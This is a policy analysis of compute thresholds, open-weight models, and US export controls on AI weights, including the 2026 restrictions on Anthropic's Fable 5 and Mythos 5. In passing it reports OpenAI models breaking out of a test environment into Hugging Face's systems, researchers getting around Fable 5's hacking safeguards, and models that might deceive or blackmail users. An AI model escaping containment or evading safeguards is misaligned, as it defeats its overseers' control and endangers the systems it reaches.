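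The simplest way to keep a threshold up to date is to revise it regularly. Heim and Koessler think that regulators should consider whether to change a threshold at least every couple of months. A law could also use a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest current model. Whether to raise or lower a threshold is not obvious. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because smaller runs then produce equally capable models. But a lower threshold covers more start-ups and universities, and experience may show that models above the existing one are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. The choice is even harder when the threshold is a ceiling, because lowering it outlaws training that was legal the year before. The draft treaty partly addresses this by also restricting research into more efficient training.

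Another remedy is to combine compute with other criteria. Heim and Koessler suggest tests of ability, to catch the most capable models, or the number of users, to catch the most widely used. The EU already allows the Commission to designate models below 10^25 operations on such grounds.

A third remedy is to count the compute used to train any model that a developer reuses. Suppose a company enlarges a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and trains it with 3 × 10^25 more. Neither run reaches 10^26, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos call this kind of reuse a possible loophole, and a rule that counts cumulative compute would close it. Distillation is harder to cover, because a developer may train a new model on the outputs of another company's model without knowing how much compute that model took.

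Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count. They suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements, so a regulator worried about models trained with 10^26 operations would set the threshold at 10^25.

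## The case against restricting models by how they were trained

Opponents of compute limits object for different reasons. Some doubt that published weights add much to existing dangers. Others think that openness makes people safer, or that the law should punish harmful uses rather than restrict general tools. Still others want rules for the most advanced AI, but would apply them to companies instead of models.

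### The harm that open weights add

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the US president, made the fullest official case for holding off on restrictions. Executive Order 14110 had called for a report on models with published weights, and NTIA drew on 332 public comments to write it. The analysis in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is based on marginal risk, the harm that publishing weights adds to what people could do anyway. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

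- it is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models;
- it goes beyond what the weights already in circulation make possible.

Suppose a new open model can write convincing phishing emails. Restricting it would prevent little harm if closed models write equally good ones on request, or if people can already download another model that does.

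NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA judged the added risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because free hacking tools were already online. Some models were already being used to cause harm, such as by generating sexual images of children, but they were far too small for a rule on large models to cover.

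The agency considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and even promoting them. It recommended monitoring because the evidence showed neither that restrictions were justified nor that they never would be. A ban would also have kept outside researchers from gathering evidence on the question. It might have driven investment abroad, and it would have achieved little if other countries kept publishing weights.

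Under NTIA's plan, the government would test leading closed models, because open models tend to gain the same abilities months or years later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Officials would set warning levels for each risk and consider restrictions once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Like Heim and Koessler, NTIA accepted compute as a first step in choosing which models to examine, but it expected any single number to go out of date. It cited Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth as many weights.

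The main problem with this approach is that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model's release, when nobody can recall the weights, as NTIA acknowledged. Comparing each model with existing weights adds to the problem, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten models could each add too little risk to justify a restriction, even if together they added a lot. NTIA warned that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to publish another, but its main safeguard was the runway. That works only if officials can act within it, and NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

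The finding on weapons also covers only the models available in mid-2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By NTIA's reasoning, such an ability in closed models is an early warning that open models may gain it too.

### US policy on open weights since 2024

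The Trump administration went further than NTIA and encouraged open weights in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. That policy came under pressure a year later because of strong Chinese open-weight models. After the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released one of them, Kimi K3, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* described a reported push within the administration to ban Chinese models.

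No ban followed. In August 2026 the White House prepared a system of voluntary government tests for advanced models before release but exempted open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is consistent with NTIA's advice to watch closed models first. The exemption may not be permanent, since open models could still face review if their abilities improve sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

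Support for open weights has had limits. The White House left them off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about those from foreign adversaries. An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, calls this a double standard. Officials have since discussed making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but have not restricted that use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The proposals aimed at open weights now depend mainly on a model's country of origin rather than its training compute.

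### The benefits of openness

People who accept that open weights add some risk may still oppose a limit because of its downsides. In July 2026, 25 companies made this case in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories came to include open-source developers such as EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they sell mostly closed models.

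Open models benefit research because academics and non-profits that cannot afford to train a large model can study the internal workings of an open one, test its safeguards and look for bias. In New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute, a Washington policy group, welcomed NTIA's recognition of such benefits.

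Open weights also increase competition. A start-up can adapt an existing model instead of training its own, and any company with servers can host it, which pushes the price of using it towards the cost of the computing. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups warned the administration in July 2026 that restricting access to foreign models could weaken start-ups and leave the AI giants with a monopoly.

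Open models also make customers less dependent on suppliers. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier, and it can keep using the model if the developer raises prices or closes down.

The argument about security is more contested. The signatories hold that more people examining a model will find more of its flaws, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Their best example is Hugging Face's response to the July break-in. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, whose safeguards could not identify Hugging Face as the defender. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions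 of open-weight models*.

The incident shows that closed models can be dangerous and that their safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence against a limit on future releases, because Hugging Face used a model that was already public, and closed developers could solve much of the problem by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but not about security. In his reply of July 2026, he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Biology worries him most, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Finding a software flaw helps the people who can fix it, but a population without immunity cannot be protected as quickly.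 Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, so that a model's treatment would depend on its test results.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while Anthropic earns its revenue from a closed model. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

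The argument about independence has also become harder to make in Washington, because many of the open models that American companies use are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection to cooperate on security if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. This would keep most of the benefits of openness, but each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

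### Governing uses instead of tools

Another view is that the law should regulate how people use models rather than how they are made. A general-purpose model can draft a contract or a fraudulent email, and its training compute does not indicate which it will do. Fraud is already a crime, whatever tool the criminal uses. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, applies this reasoning to open weights. It accepts that concerns about cybersecurity are legitimate, but argues that they are general and do not justify singling out one type of model. The institute sees a greater danger in the government favouring one way of building AI over another.

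Rules on use can also apply where the harm would happen. NTIA suggested controlling physical materials that someone might use to make a dangerous object with a model's help, and improving email filters to block phishing. Such measures work whichever model the attacker has, including models that have been released and can't be withdrawn.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would let states regulate the use of AI but bar them for three years from regulating how developers build it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also place federal duties on the largest developers, so its sponsors do not rely only on rules about use.

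Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, dispute the assumption that rules on how AI is used are less burdensome than compute thresholds. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. A rule on use can affect every business that uses AI, while a compute threshold affects a few developers. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

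Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks begin before anyone uses the model. If training produces a model that deceives people, its users will rarely be able to detect the problem and may be the first victims. A law against blackmail does little to prevent blackmail by the model itself.

Open weights make enforcement harder still, because the developer cannot see who runs them or for what. NTIA notes that licence terms forbidding certain uses are hard to enforce. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. The police would have to find each offender, usually after the harm was done, and offenders might be anonymous or abroad. That may be acceptable for ordinary fraud, which the law already handles this way, but it is much less acceptable for an attack that could kill thousands of people, because punishment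 cannot make up for the deaths.

A developer cannot control how others use a model once its weights are published. Defenders of open weights think this makes it unfair to hold the developer responsible for what strangers do with the model. Supporters of restrictions reply that publication is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse, so any duty has to apply before then.

### Regulating the company

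Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, but would base them on the developer's size. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and legislators could instead count only spending on compute.

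They prefer a spending threshold partly because training compute is getting harder to define. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model above the limit discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the limit, a regulator would have to decide whether the second model also counts as above the limit. Two states might decide differently. If the law were based on dangerous abilities instead, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

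A rule for companies can also cover risks that no single model creates. A developer might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually change after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them individually.

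A covered developer might have to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models and the precautions it had taken. It would also report major decisions made between those dates. This would avoid the need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. The duties could be as light as disclosure or as heavy as the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo.

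Recent state laws adopt part of this approach. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their strictest duties only to companies that meet both a compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such a mixture, in which a large model brings the company under the law and the duties then cover the company's conduct. They call it a possible intermediate step but say it keeps some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

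Tests based on revenue and tests based on spending can give different results. A start-up that spends $2 billion on research and earns $100 million would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test but escape California's strictest duties. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot easily avoid the law by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to handle such splits, as they already do in banking and labour law.

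Federal policy has moved in the same direction. The Obernolte–Trahan draft uses the same revenue figure as California. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of which concern how a company runs itself. The administration is also considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body under government supervision. An article in Lawfare proposes that the organisation's rules should bind every frontier developer.

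One criticism is that the existing laws require too little of the companies they cover. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that none of these laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Each company largely decides what its published framework requires. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Legislators could fix this by setting stricter duties without changing which companies the law covers.

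Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small for the law to cover, and that they have no very good answer to this. Because restrictions on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, they put more trust in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack. Open weights widen this gap in coverage, because the law applies to the company that trained the model but not to the people who get copies of it.

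## Licensing the export of weights: the US rule of January 2025

An export licence applies to anyone who sends a model's weights abroad, whether or not they trained the model, so it can cover copies that a rule for developers misses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, is the only US rule to combine such a licence with a compute threshold. The bureau issued it in the last days of the Biden administration, together with new limits on exports of AI chips.

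### Free at home, licensed abroad

The rule was based on the view that companies should be free to train, share and sell models at home, while the government decides which foreign recipients may receive the most advanced ones. BIS had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022 to keep the Chinese military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI. Those restrictions would lose much of their effect if a model's weights were diverted, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Keeping the rest of a model secret gives less protection, because developers often publish the architecture and supporting code, and a rival can reconstruct those more easily than it can train new weights.

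Export licensing also suits the law that BIS works under, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which treats American technological leadership as part of national security. A domestic limit on training would slow American developers but not foreign ones, whereas an export rule lets an American company train as large a model as it can afford. BIS also hoped for time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world.

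Export licensing does little about dangers that arise within the United States, such as misuse by an American customer or loss of control during testing. It also protects only partly against theft. The rule set security standards for weights that companies stored abroad without an individual licence, but none for weights that American developers kept in the United States, where a foreign intelligence service might also try to steal them.

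### What counted towards 10^26 operations

The rule added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the list of items that may need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations.

BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10^26 operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models, so a lower limit would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with more compute than that, to make activities that threaten national security much easier.

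The count included pre-training and all later training, but not collecting and selecting data. To show exporters how to calculate it, BIS worked through an example with a single-layer model and arrived at the usual formula, 6ND.

The rule was stricter about synthetic data, which is training material that another model has produced. A special count applied if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model:

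- The developer had to add the operations that the other model used to produce the data.
- If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations that went into training it.
- If several closed models had supplied the data, only the one with the most training compute counted.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, 40% of them on private text generated by a closed model. The closed model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and 10^24 to generate the text. The total counted under the US rule is 1.11 × 10^26, so the new model needs an export licence. If the model that generated the text had open weights, the total would be only 3.1 × 10^25. The European Commission's guidelines leave out the operations used to train that model, whether its weights are open or closed.

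This method closed the distillation loophole, but it could cover some very small models. If a closed model had generated much of the training data for a model trained with only 10^24 operations, the closed model's full total would count toward the smaller model's, even if the smaller model was far less capable. A developer that bought the data through an API might also be unable to find out the closed model's total.

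### Exclusions for open models

ECCN 4E091 did not apply to published weights, however much compute was used to train them. A company would have needed a licence to send one copy of a large closed model to a customer in India, and would probably not have got one. Yet it could have put the same weights on a public website without permission, and anyone, including people in India and China, could then have downloaded them.

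BIS did not control open weights because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and because it judged that the benefits of open models, for example to small companies and safety researchers, outweighed their risks for the time being. The decision followed NTIA's advice of July 2024 to monitor open weights rather than restrict them.

People who adapted open models also had some room to keep their versions private. A closed model derived from published weights stayed outside the rule if the additional training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself gives the higher number.)

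The reference figure also determined which closed models were free to leave. It was the number of operations that someone using the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations than this needed no licence, since a hostile government would have little reason to steal it when it could download something as good. If R is the reference figure, the limit L that applied in practice was therefore:

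L = the larger of 10^26 and R

Once R had risen, it could not fall. BIS did not adjust the figure for later improvements in training methods, so that exporters could rely on it.

### How the limit would have risen

Suppose there are three closed models, A, B and C, and the best open model is Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. R is then well below 10^26, and the limit is 10^26. Another developer then publishes a much better model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If matching it with the best published methods would also take 2 × 10^26 operations, R and the limit both rise to that number.

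| Closed model | Training operations | Before the new open model (limit 10^26) | After it (limit 2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10^25 | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |
| B | 1.5 × 10^26 | Covered | Outside the rule |
| C | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |

Model B's developer may now send the weights abroad without a licence, although neither the model nor the rule has changed. The allowance for further training of open models also doubles, from 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations.

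However, the result depends on how efficiently the developer trained the new open model. If published methods could match it with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would rise only to that figure and model B would still need a licence. To make this estimate, an exporter could rely on published guidance from BIS, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model. The limit would have risen automatically in law, but a cautious company would have waited for one of these agencies to confirm it.

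The nationality of the open model's developer made no difference, so a Chinese company could have raised the American limit by publishing a strong enough model.

BIS meant the exclusion to free closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, but the test compared the number of operations used in training, not ability. BIS noted that closed developers had private methods that produced more capable models from the same compute. Model B might therefore be considerably better than the open model that released it from control, and worth stealing.

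### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement covered every country. It applied to exports from the United States, to shipments from one foreign country to another, and to transfers between parties inside a foreign country. A general exception allowed many transfers to companies from 18 allied countries and territories: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

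Eligibility for the exception depended on where the recipient and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters, and on where the weights would go. A company from the United States or one of the 18 countries could hold weights in almost any country, provided its storage met the security standards. The exception did not cover Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies from elsewhere could not use the exception, even for a data centre in an allied country.

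| Recipient | Place of storage | Treatment of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| French company | France | No individual licence, if storage is secure |
| American cloud company | Its own data centre in Brazil | No individual licence, if storage is secure |
| Brazilian company | Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| German subsidiary of a Brazilian company | Germany | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
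| American company | China | Licence needed, exception not available |

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. BIS argued that a single diversion could do extreme damage, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently. BIS treated chips less strictly, presuming approval of exports up to a quota for most countries outside the allied group.

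Inside the United States, the rule would mainly have affected deemed exports, such as letting a foreign engineer see controlled weights in a California office. It exempted permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the 18 allies, whatever the employee's nationality. AI laboratories could therefore have kept their foreign staff without applying for a licence for each person.

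The rule also treated it as a warning sign when an American cloud company trained a covered model for a customer whose parent company was outside the allied group, because there was a substantial risk that the customer would send the weights to the parent's country. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to get one.

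### Weights trained in other countries

A rule limited to weights trained in the United States would have given developers a reason to train elsewhere. BIS therefore wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, which extended US jurisdiction to covered weights that companies produced abroad with equipment controlled under US export law. The rule treated a data centre as a factory, its chips and servers as "major components" of the factory, and the weights as its product.

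Suppose a company from the United Arab Emirates trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi. It would have needed an American licence to send the weights to an Indian partner, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. This would have applied even though no American company had worked on the model and the weights had never been in the United States. A French company that trained the same model in Paris would also have come under US jurisdiction, but it could have used the exception to keep the weights in France or in its own secure data centre in India.

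Weights trained on controlled chips stayed under US jurisdiction even if a company trained them further on uncontrolled chips. A developer could have avoided the rule by training entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction, if it had enough of them. BIS considered this unlikely because training at that scale required advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology.

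The quotas on chips supported the control on weights by limiting who could train a large model. BIS measures a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. An approved data-centre company from outside the allied group could have installed the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in each country in early 2025, with the limit rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS believed this would keep such companies' clusters about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models.

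### Storage and API access

The storage conditions are in a supplement to the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in plain text. A company that held covered weights under the exception needed to meet them by 15 January 2026. It had to:

- meet standards based on those for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year;
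- have no windows in the core server areas, and either keep guards on patrol around the clock or install an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes;
- store the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data;
- vet the people who could enter the data centre alone, and run a programme to detect insider threats;
- limit how quickly data could leave through every connection to the weights.

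Under the last condition, if someone could extract the full weights through a connection within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. Copying an 810-gigabyte file, the size of Llama 3.1 405B in a common format, would take six months at about 51 kilobytes per second. Home internet connections are much faster than that, so almost any commercially useful connection to a model of this size would have required such an API.

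The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an API. A bank in Brazil could not easily have obtained the weights of a covered American model, but it could still have sent the model as many queries as it liked. BIS wanted to control where the weights were while letting the model's benefits spread. It said it would forbid approved data centres abroad from selling API access only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. In June 2026, BIS addressed API access by sending letters to individual companies about named models.

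### The licence compared with a threshold on development

Export rules and development rules can set the same threshold but regulate different people for different acts. The table compares ECCN 4E091 with the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

| | Export licence under ECCN 4E091 | Threshold on development |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A transfer of covered weights to a foreign recipient | Training above 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (California) |
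| Person bound | Anyone who sends the weights, including a customer, cloud company or foreign firm | The developer |
| Act regulated | Moving the weights | Training, testing, securing and releasing the model |
| Legal authority | Existing export law, applied by an agency | A new law from a legislature |
| Open weights | Outside the rule | Covered above the threshold |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations, civil fines, loss of export rights | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (EU), or $1 million per violation (California) |

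Someone who trained a model with 10^27 operations and did not export it would have had duties only under a development threshold, while a customer who bought a copy of the weights and sent it to an office in Vietnam would have had duties only under the export rule. The two kinds of rule also encourage different behaviour. Publishing the weights removed every restriction on sending them abroad under the export rule, but it triggers a transparency report under SB 53, which requires less disclosure from a company that trains a model only for its own use.

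The Export Control Reform Act let BIS issue the export rule quickly, without first publishing a draft for comment. A later administration could also withdraw it quickly, without asking Congress, whereas changing the threshold in SB 53 requires a new law.

The 2018 act covers commodities, software and technology but does not mention model weights, so BIS had to treat them as a kind of technology. A House bill, the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act, would have settled the question by giving the Commerce Department express authority to control exports of AI systems that threaten national security. It defined those systems by their dangerous abilities, without a fixed compute figure, and let the department refine the definition. It would also have allowed the department to require licenses for Americans' work with foreigners on such systems,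 even when no file crossed a border. Representative Michael McCaul and colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2024, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month, but it lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. BIS issued its own rule ten days later under the existing law.

### From non-enforcement to removal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The risk-analysis company Kharon reports that BIS had told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, citing damage to relations with dozens of countries as one reason. In practice, companies therefore never had to apply for a licence to export weights.

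The text of the rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was a rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House budget office in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS said at the time that it planned to rescind parts of the old rule and issue a simpler one.

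Non-enforcement affected chips and weights differently. Under BIS guidance quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), the policy does not cover chips for companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. Licence requirements for those companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule and stayed in force. Weights had no earlier control of their own, so once BIS stopped enforcing ECCN 4E091, a company could send even the largest closed model to most of the world without a licence, as long as it respected general bans on particular recipients and uses.

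BIS removed the category on 19 November 2026, a few weeks after China had proposed a licence for exporting models.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

The rule that removed ECCN 4E091 did not replace it with another control on weights. It covers chips and remote access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release that uses the administration's name for AI, credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting, in third countries, chips they may not buy.

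A seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of TPP. Digitally linked data centres count together if they can share work as a single system. The requirement also applies if the owner of the chips starts serving such customers later. Data centres that served them before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

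The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. American companies' own operations there are exempt, subject to reporting. BIS kept the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide scope for the foreign direct product rule on chips.

The new threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. Language models commonly train with 16-bit numbers, so dividing 12 million by 16 gives a speed of 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. At that speed:

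10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 1.33 × 10^8 seconds, or about 4.2 years

Real training runs fall well short of top speed. At 40% of top speed, the cluster would need about 10.6 years to reach 10^26 operations, or more than five years with 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. To reach that total in 90 days without 8-bit numbers, a developer would need about 43 times as much computing power, or more than 32,000 H100 chips.

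The November threshold is therefore far too low to single out companies training models of the size ECCN 4E091 covered. It also restricts customers who train smaller models or run existing ones. A cluster of 750 H100 chips fills about 94 standard eight-chip machines. One or two such machines can run Llama 3.1 405B, so the cluster could run dozens of copies at once. A Chinese company can still download Llama's weights freely, but a data centre abroad that rents it more computing than the threshold allows may be unable to buy advanced chips without a licence.

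## Restricting named models: the US export letters of June 2026

Officials could assess a finished model and restrict it by name if they find it dangerous, instead of setting a compute threshold. In a June 2026 essay quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. He also wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Days after the essay, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's own models by private letter.

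### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, groups models by ability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

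Developers could ask whether a model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners, which might include critical infrastructure operators that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems.

The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to take part in this voluntary scheme and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order disclaimed any authority for compulsory licensing only in its section on model releases, and it did not change the government's powers under other laws, including export law.

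### From the shutdown to the return of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A compute threshold could not have distinguished between them because they share that model.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of the safeguards meant to prevent Fable 5 from being misused for hacking, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times'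 *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the restriction covered some of Anthropic's staff.

The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

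Over the next few days Anthropic's engineers met officials, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

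Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Mythos 5 initially remained limited to some US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

Anthropic had meanwhile added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to new models with national-security significance and to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards.

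### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public draft or comment period. BIS used one in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to The National Law Review.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter of 12 June:

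- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

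Lawyers doubted whether either ground covered API access, since customers never receive the weights. BIS had held in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

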